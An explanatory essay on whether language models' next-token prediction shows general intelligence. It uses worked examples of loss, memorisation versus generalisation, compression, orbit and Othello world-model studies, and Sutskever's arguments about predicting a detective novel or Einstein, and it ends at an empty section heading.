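# Whether predicting known facts shows general intelligence, and new situations as the test

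## What a language model is trained to predict

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from enormous amounts of human-written text, and their developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about what success at prediction shows. Some hold that a program cannot predict human writing well without intelligence. Others answer that a model may produce what Einstein would say without being able to make his discoveries, and that only performance in situations unlike the training material is evidence of intelligence. Both sides rely on terms that everyday speech uses loosely, most of which can be defined using a sum such as 417 + 268.

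### Next-token prediction and loss

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to imitate English using only statistics. The mathematician Geordie Williamson describes the method in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). Shannon opened a book at a random page, read until he met the word he had last written down, copied out the word that followed it, and then did the same with the new word. One result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", which makes sense for a few words at a time. The method fails with longer contexts because many ordinary strings of words have never occurred before, so a program that only looks up what came next last time will often find no match. For example, when Williamson wrote his notes, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna".

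Modern models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("echidna" takes three in Williamson's example). The model is a neural network, usually a transformer. It takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Its output depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This training task is called next-token prediction.

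The penalty for poor prediction is the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true continuation. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

- a true next word given probability 1/2 costs 1 bit;
- one given 1/8 costs 3 bits;
- one given 1/1,024 costs 10 bits;
- one given probability 1 costs nothing.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens' losses, measured in bits, add up. If the model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the pair has a probability of 1/16 and a loss of 4 bits, an average of 2 bits per token.

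Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because perfect prediction means giving each possible next word the right probability, not getting every word right. Suppose that after a certain opening, half of all writers put "cat" and half put "dog". The best possible forecast gives each word a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives "cat" 3/4 and "dog" 1/4 loses 0.42 bits when the word is "cat" and 2 bits when it is "dog", or about 1.21 bits on average. No forecaster can average less than 1 bit here, and Shannon called this minimum the entropy.

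Loss falls predictably as developers enlarge the model and its training text. Williamson gives the usual form of this scaling law as L(N, D) = L∞ + AN^(−α) + BD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, L∞ the entropy of the text, and the remaining letters constants that researchers fit to experiments. A company can use the formula to estimate a model's loss before training it. The formula cannot be used to predict which questions the model will answer correctly, a matter Williamson describes as still subtle, partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a wrong digit in a sum barely affects it.

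### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first training stage. Williamson suggests thinking of a model that has only been pretrained as "a slightly lossy compression of the internet", likely to produce insults, lies and gibberish about as often as they appear on the internet. Developers make it useful with further training, including reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer (a person, another model, or a program that checks answers) rates the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

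Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts what somebody wrote, even when the text is wrong. Suppose a web page gives 417 + 268 as 675. Pretraining on that page penalizes a model that puts its probability on the correct total, 685. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks sums rewards an attempt that ends in 685, regardless of what is written on any page.

For this reason, "only a next-token predictor" describes a 2026 model's pretraining but not the whole model. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but after reinforcement learning these probabilities are no longer forecasts of existing text. Many products also run the model inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), the Google researchers Bie, Dick and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add long numbers and allowed it to run code.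 It usually wrote a short Python script and copied out the result.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers the common objection that all this amounts to extra layers on top of a predictor. It argues that the objection confuses the task that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a mathematics problem is not thinking about either. The analogy shows that a model trained to predict is not necessarily limited to repeating likely words, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular model reasons well. Finding that out requires examining the model. Outsiders also can't easily work out how much the later training contributes, because the leading laboratories, as Williamson notes, keep many of its details secret.

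### The table of sums

Suppose two programs answer addition questions. The table program looks up each question in a long list of sums it has seen, stored with their totals. The adding program works through the columns and carries where necessary. Both give the right total with probability 1 for any sum in the list, so both have a loss of 0 bits, and more questions from the list can't distinguish them. The sum 417 + 268 is not in the list. The adding program answers 685, and its loss is again 0 bits. If the table program spreads its probability evenly over the 1,799 totals that two three-digit numbers can make, its loss is about 10.8 bits. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same case, using addition on a seven-hour clock with three stored answers and the unseen pair 2 and 4.

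Recall means producing an answer because it, or something very close to it, was in the training material. The table program only recalls, from its store of correct totals. Generalisation means succeeding on cases that differ from the training cases, as when the adding program handles 417 + 268. Ability is what a system can do across a range of tasks, as opposed to one output that looks right. Only the adding program has the ability to add, but someone who sees just "685" on a screen cannot tell which program produced it.

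OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, seems to have answered at least one addition problem from memory. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that it correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with 99999999. When the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 still answered 99999999, although the correct total is 21111110. They guessed that the first sum appears often on the internet and the second rarely. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a literature survey, also notes that models' accuracy in arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers occur in bodies of text. GPT-3's accuracy also fell steeply as the numbers got longer. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), when the prompt included worked examples, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit ones and 25.5% of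 four-digit ones. GPT-3 could have memorized only some sums, but an unreliable method of adding could also explain the drop.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training material. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, acknowledged that the model might have trained on some of its own tests, since its text came from the internet. If someone publishes 417 + 268 = 685, a correct answer to that sum no longer shows that a model later trained on the page can add. But contamination does not prove that a model recalled the answer, since the adding program would still add even if it had been given the answer beforehand.

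Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, try to separate memorization from generalization by measuring how many bits a trained model saves in encoding a particular item, beyond what a reference model of the general pattern already saves. By this measure, a correct sum shows little memorization, because anything that can add could supply the total, whereas a memorized string of random digits counts in full. They estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, though this extrapolates from experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. One real 8-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 7 terabytes of text, so it could not store all of that text, but it would still have plenty of room for popular test questions.

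### From a stored table to a rule

Which of the two programs a neural network comes to resemble depends on its training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of such a table. In some runs, accuracy on the unseen entries rose from chance to perfect long after the networks had fitted the training entries. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses addition modulo 97, in which totals start again from 0 on reaching 97. Of the 9,409 pairs, 1,882 are used for training and 7,527 for testing. The small training share matters because networks trained on a larger one generalise without the delay. During the delay the training score is already at its maximum, so the later improvement appears only on the held-out pairs.

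Next-token prediction is compatible with this kind of learning. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small next-token model on binary addition and multiplication and found that it generalised beyond its training data. They chose binary because a small change in the input can change the output abruptly, so averaging the answers to similar problems does not work.

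A model can succeed on unseen problems that differ only slightly from its training data. The small model in *Assign and Add* (2026) scored over 98% on its test and could complete b + 14 after training on 14 + b, which is a small change. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small model solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly, but scored 0% on additions with inputs from 0 to 19. Saying that a model "generalises" is therefore not very informative without saying how far the new problems were from its training data.

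A correct answer to 417 + 268 also leaves some doubt about whether the program has learned addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) makes this point with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke imagined a person who has only ever added numbers below 57, and invented an operation called "quus", which equals ordinary addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Everything the person has done so far fits "plus" and "quus" equally well. In the same way, a program that adds numbers correctly below 1,000 and otherwise answers 5 would get 417 + 268 right. The unseen sum rules out the table, but no finite set of sums can rule out every defective rule.

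Applied strictly, the argument would mean that we couldn't credit anyone with the ability to add, since an accountant's record of sums is finite too. Barman and colleagues point out one difference, which is that other people keep correcting a human speaker, while a benchmark is a fixed list. It is still worth testing models on increasingly unfamiliar problems and inspecting their failures. Barman and colleagues gave models a written rule for adding digit by digit, and the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 90% correct on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones. Even at five digits, it had executed the rule correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct totals.

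Errors on long numbers need not mean that a model lacks the rule, though. Bie and colleagues gave leading models of 2025, since superseded, random sums of up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell for every model that could not run code. Most of the errors came from shifting a number out of its column or carrying incorrectly, which together accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A lookup table would not make carrying errors, and no training text could cover more than a tiny fraction of the roughly 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers. The carrying errors were roughly independent of one another. If each risky carry fails 2% of the time, a sum with ten of them comes out right about 82% of the time, and a sum with forty about 45%. Barman and colleagues allow for such errors, but they count a sudden collapse in accuracy beyond the training lengths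 as evidence that the model never had the rule.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, reports what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and another that determines its last digit. The last-digit path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as a schoolchild does. Recall and computation can therefore be parts of one ability, and real models may lie anywhere between the two imaginary programs.

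### Three questions

Arguments about prediction and intelligence often run three questions together.

A perfect predictor would be a program with the lowest possible loss on all text, including sums that nobody has yet written down. The table program is not one. Williamson holds that very good prediction requires some sort of understanding, which is one answer to the question of whether a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent. This view leaves open how close any existing model comes to perfect prediction.

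Whether success on familiar material shows ability is a question about evidence from actual systems. Someone can believe that perfect prediction would require intelligence and still deny that a high score on published exam questions shows any, because the model could have recalled the answers. But it is a mistake to conclude from the training task alone that a model has no ability, without looking at how it handles unfamiliar questions.

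The sum 417 + 268 works as a test of ability because we know what the table contains, we can say how far the new sum is from those entries, and everyone agrees on the answer. But when a model has been trained on much of the internet, the tester seldom has a full list of its training data. There is also no agreed measure of how unfamiliar a problem in physics or law is. And if nobody has solved the problem, there may be no answer to check against.

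## Does predicting text well require understanding?

In a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting text well requires understanding it. His example is the last page of a mystery novel, where the detective is about to say who committed the crime and the next word is the name. A reader who has paid close attention can often narrow the choice to two or three characters. Sutskever held that a model could guess as well as that reader only by understanding the book deeply.

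### The detective novel

The argument has four steps:

1. The name depends on the plot: who had a motive, who was where, who lied.
2. In a new novel, a model can predict the name reliably only by following the plot.
3. Following a plot is a form of understanding.
4. So training that makes a model reliable at such predictions also brings understanding.

Step 2 requires the mystery novel to be new to the model, though Sutskever did not use the word "new". Online reviews and summaries name the murderer in famous mysteries, so a model could simply recall the name. Even an unpublished novel may not be new enough. If an author always makes the family doctor guilty, a model trained on her first twenty books can name the doctor in the twenty-first without following the plot.

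Shortcuts like this can also explain part of an improvement in prediction. A model that can't tell which of six suspects is guilty gives each a probability of 1/6 and loses 2.6 bits on the name. If it correctly rules out two because culprits in this genre are seldom the obvious suspects, its loss falls to 2 bits. If it then follows the plot well enough to narrow the suspects to two, its loss falls to 1 bit. Step 2 is therefore plausible only for the improvement that remains once the model has used every simpler clue.

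Williamson gives a mathematical example that leaves less room for guessing. He hides one symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's standard textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Anyone used to reading proofs can see that the symbol must stand for a point. To be nearly certain which point, a reader has to know some geometry and have read the previous page. But a model may have memorised the book, so this test also needs a proof the model has not seen.

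Step 3 depends on what "understanding" means. Sutskever called it a nebulous concept and described his argument as intuitive. He preferred to judge a computer's intelligence by how many human tasks it can do. By that standard, a program that reliably names culprits in new novels has at least one ability of an attentive reader. Unlike understanding, prediction is something researchers can measure directly and train a model to improve, which was part of its appeal to him.

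### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's intuition has a mathematical counterpart in the theory of compression, which goes back to Shannon's 1948 work. A lossless compressor stores a text in fewer bits so that someone else can recover it exactly. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe how any predictive model can serve as a lossless compressor using arithmetic coding.

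The sender and the receiver both have a copy of the model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. The sender keeps the share of the token that actually came first, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and repeats this to the end of the text. The message is a binary number that identifies the final interval. If a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the final interval is 1/16 wide, and identifying it takes about 4 bits, the same as the loss. The receiver repeats the divisions to recover the tokens. With exact arithmetic, the message is never more than 2 bits longer than the total loss, however long the text.

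Lowering a model's loss therefore improves its compression by the same amount. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) likewise notes that, in current systems, the compressed length depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines every predictor anyone could write as a computer program. A program of length ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count for more. The ideal predictor's total loss on any text therefore exceeds that of a given program by at most the program's length. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a million-token sequence perfectly, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per token. It would pick up any regularity that a short program can express, including ones nobody has noticed. No computer can run this predictor exactly, but it shows why some researchers treat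 prediction as a general form of learning. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has long argued that a model that compresses well also generalises well. In 2006 he introduced a standard test of compression, which uses the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file.

Delétang and colleagues tested the idea on language models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of greyscale photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text well but more than doubled the size of the image data. Chinchilla's predictive skill therefore carried over to material unlike most of its training data. This is weak evidence of understanding, though,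 because PNG and FLAC also compress such data and nobody thinks they understand pictures or speech.

These percentages leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but adding the model itself to the compressed file raised the figure to about 1,409%. Counting the model helps guard against memorisation, because the size of the table program in the previous section would then include its whole list of sums. But it also penalises any large model tested on a small amount of data. The same 14 gigabytes of parameters would add only a small percentage when compressing thousands of gigabytes.

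*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measured how well pretrained models compress external text and compared the results with their benchmark scores. It reports a nearly linear relationship. This makes loss a useful overall indicator, but it does not show that good prediction requires any particular ability, because enlarging a model and its training data usually improves its spelling, factual knowledge and reasoning together.

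### A rare inference in the average loss

Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a deep inference, such as the name of the culprit or a key step in a proof. Suppose also that a model's loss on each of these tokens is 10 bits if it can't make the inference and 1 bit if it can. Making the inference then reduces the total loss by 9 bits per 10,000 tokens, so the average loss falls by only 0.0009 bits per token.

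If the first model averages 2 bits per token, the second averages 1.9991. A third model that lacks the ability but is 0.001 bits better on ordinary words would have a lower loss than either. The effect is even smaller in Sutskever's example. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with six suspects, knowing the culprit for certain on the last page reduces the total loss by 2.6 bits, or about 0.00003 bits per token. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still fail completely at the predictions that motivate the argument.

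Defenders of the argument can reply that training still rewards the gain, even if it is small when averaged over all tokens. Ten trillion tokens of training text would contain a billion of these difficult tokens, and the ability would save 9 billion bits on them. Adding a program for the inference would therefore improve compression overall if the program took up less than about 1.1 gigabytes. This is a good reason to expect training to favour the ability, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A network of limited size may save more bits by learning more common patterns first, and it may get part of the saving from shortcuts.

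The reply is stronger for a model whose loss is close to the minimum. If the lowest possible loss were 1.5 bits per token, a model at 1.5005 could not lack an ability worth 0.0009 bits, unless it had another way of predicting those tokens equally well. But nobody knows the minimum for human text to four decimal places, and researchers can only estimate it by fitting the scaling law to experiments. A tester who wants to know whether a model can make the inference should measure its loss on the difficult tokens alone, using new text, because the loss on those tokens is 10 bits without the inference and 1 bit with it.

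Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a general link between a model's next-token loss and detectable flaws in its text. They consider a checker, a program of limited size that examines *k* tokens at a time for a flaw that distinguishes the model's text from real documents. If the checker flags the model's text more often than the real text by a margin *a*, then some larger model has a next-token loss lower by at least *a*²/4*k*. So if no modest enlargement of a model can reduce its loss by that much, no such checker can flag its text more often than real text by that margin. If the documents were multi-step calculations that a small program can verify, this model would produce correct ones. Its developers could achieve this by minimising loss, without knowing about the checker.

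The theorem also shows that a flaw may add very little to the loss. With passages of 10 tokens and a margin of 10 percentage points, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.0004 bits per token. If the flaw appears in only one passage in 10,000, the guarantee shrinks to less than a billionth of a bit. The proof is about recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and it assumes that training reaches the lowest loss possible for a given size. Here too, "new" documents are ones that the model has not seen but that come from the same source as the training documents, so the theorem does not establish how the model would handle a different kind of document.

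Computation also limits how well a model can predict text. Cao and Vempala give the example of text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person can write such a sentence by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the factors, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the same kind of gap to argue that predicting text can require more ability than writing it.

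### The planets

The detective argument holds only if good predictions require the deeper explanation. That condition can fail for planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict positions would also arrive at Newton's law.

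They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, which gave them 20 billion tokens of training data. On this they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is a perfect score.)

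The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of new examples, this time to output the force on a planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of the answers. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times.

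A smaller test covered three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the path of a planet in five solar systems, with 10 of the 450 force values filled in, but was not told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training text contains a great deal about gravity. The test was small, newer models have replaced all three, and a model could know the law of gravity but fail to recognise unlabelled numbers as forces.

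The simulation's design explains much of the main result. It left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet in effect followed a fixed ellipse. A forecaster who knows the ellipse and the planet's timing along it can work out every later position without calculating a force. The forecaster would need Newton's law for something like a comet passing close to Jupiter, but the training data contained no such cases.

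Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the bins were one cause of the failure. A model starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours, and Vafa's model never fully learned which positions lie close together. It could therefore hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

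They examined these models with linear probes. A probe is a program that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of that activity, so it can do little of the calculation itself. When a model had access to the previous 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it had access to only the last two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions less well (about 0.9).

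The models with the longer view also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The model that resembled Kepler therefore had the lower error, and the researchers got the Newtonian model by restricting its input. This is a counterexample to the idea that better prediction always brings a deeper explanation. The Keplerian model still captured real structure, the elliptical orbit whose discovery made Kepler famous. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian model would do better in situations strictly outside the training data, but they present this as speculation.

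Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the way Vafa's group tested the model. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it may destroy the knowledge the experimenters hope to find. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and read it with a linear probe. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, against 0.05 for the fine-tuned model. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model's own computation evidently contributed to the result. A formula search on the probe's readings found a 1/r² term, mixed with a leftover term that is not in Newton's law.

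They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. Training on it weakened the model's internal traces of speed and distance. This seems to explain the solar-system test better than the five strange formulas, because those came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose suns, according to Vafa and colleagues, varied in mass. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained. The probe also learned from examples of the true force, which had to come from someone who already knew Newton's law. The model had not discovered the law, but it contained enough information for a physicist to approximately reconstruct the force, which is much more than Vafa's test suggested.

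### Othello and other inner models

The best-known evidence that a predictor can form an inner model of its subject comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. The legal moves depend on the current colours of the squares, which can change many times in a game. In work first released in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves.

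*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates why the next finding matters with a story about a bird that overhears games of Othello and calls out legal moves. The bird might have learned only which calls tend to follow which. But if you then found two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid, showing the exact state of your current game, you would naturally conclude that the bird had been keeping track of the board.

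Li's group used probes to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal for the altered board instead of the real one. A probe alone shows only that the information is present, but the change in predicted moves shows that the model uses it.

The successful probes were nonlinear, so they might have worked out the board themselves instead of reading it from the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while nonlinear ones got as few as 1.7% wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt in 2023 by showing that linear probes work well if they label each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point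 of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Altering the model's internal state along the directions these probes found changed its moves in the same way.

Later studies have repeated the result and tested it more strictly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and very similar features across models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses the objection that much of an Othello board, such as which squares are still empty, is easy to guess from the list of moves. It first measured how much of the board a probe could predict without working out any flips, and counted only success beyond that. A linear probe with the "mine" and "yours" labels got 99% of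 squares right and recovered 92% of what the flips add.

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello, with less favorable results. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when they fine-tuned it on small sets of arbitrary yes-or-no labels for boards, it often gave different answers for two orders of play that lead to the same board. On this measure it did no better than a network with no training on Othello. They suspect that models trained on the game tend to keep only enough information about the board to work out the legal moves.

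This conflict may be smaller than it looks. If a model gets each square right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only about 53% of the time, so we should expect errors in the full board. In another test from the same paper, training on the game clearly helped. The trained transformer correctly identified whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network without that training. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is good enough to help answer some new questions about the game, but the model also uses other information about the sequence of moves.

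The Othello and orbit experiments also differ in what their predictions require. Predicting legal moves requires the colours of at least the relevant squares, and the models learned them. A planet's position on its ellipse can be predicted without the force, and Liu's best predictors represented the ellipse more accurately than the force. In both cases, training produced roughly the structure that the predictions required. So in the detective argument, whether a model trained to predict mysteries would learn to follow their plots depends on whether its training novels can be predicted in some easier way.

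Researchers have found inner models of simple quantities in full-sized language models too. Astral Codex Ten discusses an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. Claude has to infer the width from earlier lines and track how far along the current line it is. The study found that Claude represents these two counts as positions along a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares them by an operation equivalent to rotating the curve. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found a map of the world in a language model's internal activity.

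A character count and a map are much simpler than a plot, and researchers can check them against known answers. They would find it harder to define what a probe should look for to tell whether a model has worked out who committed a crime. The nearest equivalent to flipping a disc in Othello would be to change the decisive clue in an unpublished mystery and see whether the model shifts probability to a different suspect.

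## Does predicting what a famous person would say require that person's ability?

Sutskever's detective example is about predicting a single word in a book, but in March 2023 he made a bolder claim about predicting a whole person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that you can ask a smart enough model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" He said that perhaps no such person exists, but he thought there was a good chance that the model could extrapolate how such a person would behave.

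Patel asked where the model would get the insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must have learned a good deal about those causes. It could then predict what someone with an unusual combination of characteristics would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

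The claim is easier to examine with a real person because we can compare a prediction with what the person said. Albert Einstein is the usual example.

### The argument and the chess computer

Applied to Einstein, the argument runs:

1. Predicting what Einstein would say in every situation requires Einstein's ability.
2. The model predicts what Einstein would say.
3. So the model has Einstein's ability.

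The classic example supporting the first premise is about chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did just by making the same moves. Similarly, anyone who could write out Einstein's next paper before he did would already have the physics in it.

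Predicting a chess player's moves requires that player's ability only if the predictions are exact and cover every position. Someone who has memorised all of Deep Blue's published games can name each move in them correctly, but this doesn't help once an opponent plays differently. Vaguer predictions need even less skill. As Arbital points out, the stronger we think a chess program is, the more confident we are that it will win, even as we become less sure of its next move. In 1912, a colleague who couldn't write down any of the equations could still have bet that Einstein would produce an important theory of gravity.

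The evidence for the second premise usually comes from questions that Einstein answered, or that physicists and biographers have since answered for him. The first premise covers every situation, including ones that nobody has written about. "Predicts" therefore means different things in the two premises, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a test contains 1,000 of Einstein's statements, and 995 of them repeat or apply something already known, while five were new to physics. A model that gets only the 995 right has predicted 99.5% of the statements without showing any of the ability that made Einstein famous.

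A defender can repair the argument by requiring the model to predict what Einstein would say in new situations too. The only convincing evidence that it does so would be good solutions to new problems in physics, and these would show ability whether or not the model wrote them in Einstein's voice. This is even clearer with Sutskever's imaginary person, because there is no record of what that person said. We can check the prediction only by finding out independently whether the advice is good.

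In a second interview with Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which bears on how far they can extrapolate. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

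This is consistent with his 2023 claim, which was about a model that is "smart enough". But that claim depends on the model extrapolating from ordinary people to an extraordinary one, and a model that generalises poorly is likely to extrapolate badly. His example was about 2025 models and their training on programming problems, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a model can predict a person.

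### What people imagine a genius would say

Another objection is that a predictor of human text can only produce what people think a superior mind would say. Suppose a novel contains the line "The wisest woman in the world considered the question and replied". An ordinary novelist wrote the reply, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting that reply rather than a wiser one.

The objection is weaker for Einstein, who wrote his own papers. But other people have written far more about him than he wrote, including invented quotations. A model predicting what "Einstein" says next in a text may therefore produce what the popular character would say instead of what the physicist would.

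However, the objection is about what a model would write after a particular opening, and the model may be able to write something better. A model that has learned a lot of physics might do better with an opening that usually comes before correct answers, such as the heading of a textbook's solutions section. Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further, since it can reward correct answers directly. So asking a model that has only been pretrained what a genius would say may be a poor way to get its best answers, though it is still unclear whether the model has any unusual insight.

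New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us* (2024), a blog post about the 2023 interview, argues instead that Sutskever confuses the world with people's thoughts about it. A model trained on text may approximate how people think, but the reality they are thinking about is not in the text. The post also objects that ordinary authors contradict one another, and that nobody can combine the views of flat-earthers and astronomers into those of one wise person.

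A model has to predict what both flat-earthers and astronomers write. It can do this well even though they contradict each other, because it can usually tell from the context which of them is writing. It doesn't need to work out the shape of the Earth to do this, so predicting both well doesn't guarantee that it knows which is right.

The blog's main point seems too strong. Text can contain information about things that no author described. For example, Othello-GPT learned to track the board from lists of moves alone. An astronomer's table of a planet's positions contains information about its orbit, whatever the astronomer believed. Einstein worked mainly from other people's published results. But somebody still has to draw the new conclusion from those results, and predicting the opinions of the people who wrote them down doesn't require drawing it.

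### Four things a model can match

"Sounds like Einstein" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much a model needs in order to achieve them.

| What the model matches | Example | What would be enough to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Explaining physics with trains and beams of light | Samples of his writing |
| Stated opinions | Rejecting the idea that chance is fundamental in quantum mechanics | His letters, or somebody's account of them |
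| Known conclusions | Whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion | A textbook on relativity |
| The power to reach new conclusions | Getting from the physics of 1904 to relativity | Working it out, since no text yet contains the answer |

According to Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, two lightning strikes that are simultaneous for a man beside a railway are generally not simultaneous for a passenger on a passing train. A present-day model can state this result, explain it correctly and imitate Einstein's prose well by drawing on text written after 1905. A physics student can also state the result, but that doesn't show that she could have discovered relativity.

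The student can also apply the theory. If a clock moves past her at 60% of the speed of light, she can calculate that 12.5 seconds go by for her while the clock counts 10. A model that gets such calculations right for speeds and times it hasn't seen is doing more than recalling an answer. It has the ability to use a theory, but one that somebody else supplied.

In 1904, Einstein was a patent examiner in Bern and had not yet worked out special relativity, so an accurate prediction of his dinner conversation that year would not include it. Predicting in 1904 the paper on relativity that he completed in June 1905 would require his ability. A model could predict what he would say on nearly every day of his life without being able to produce that paper.

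Telling a present-day model to pretend that the year is 1904 isn't enough, because the later physics is still in its parameters. It may propose relativity because it recalls the theory, or fail to propose it because it is faithfully playing a physicist of 1904. A fairer test requires a model trained only on text from before relativity, which some researchers have tried to build.

### The Dennett experiment

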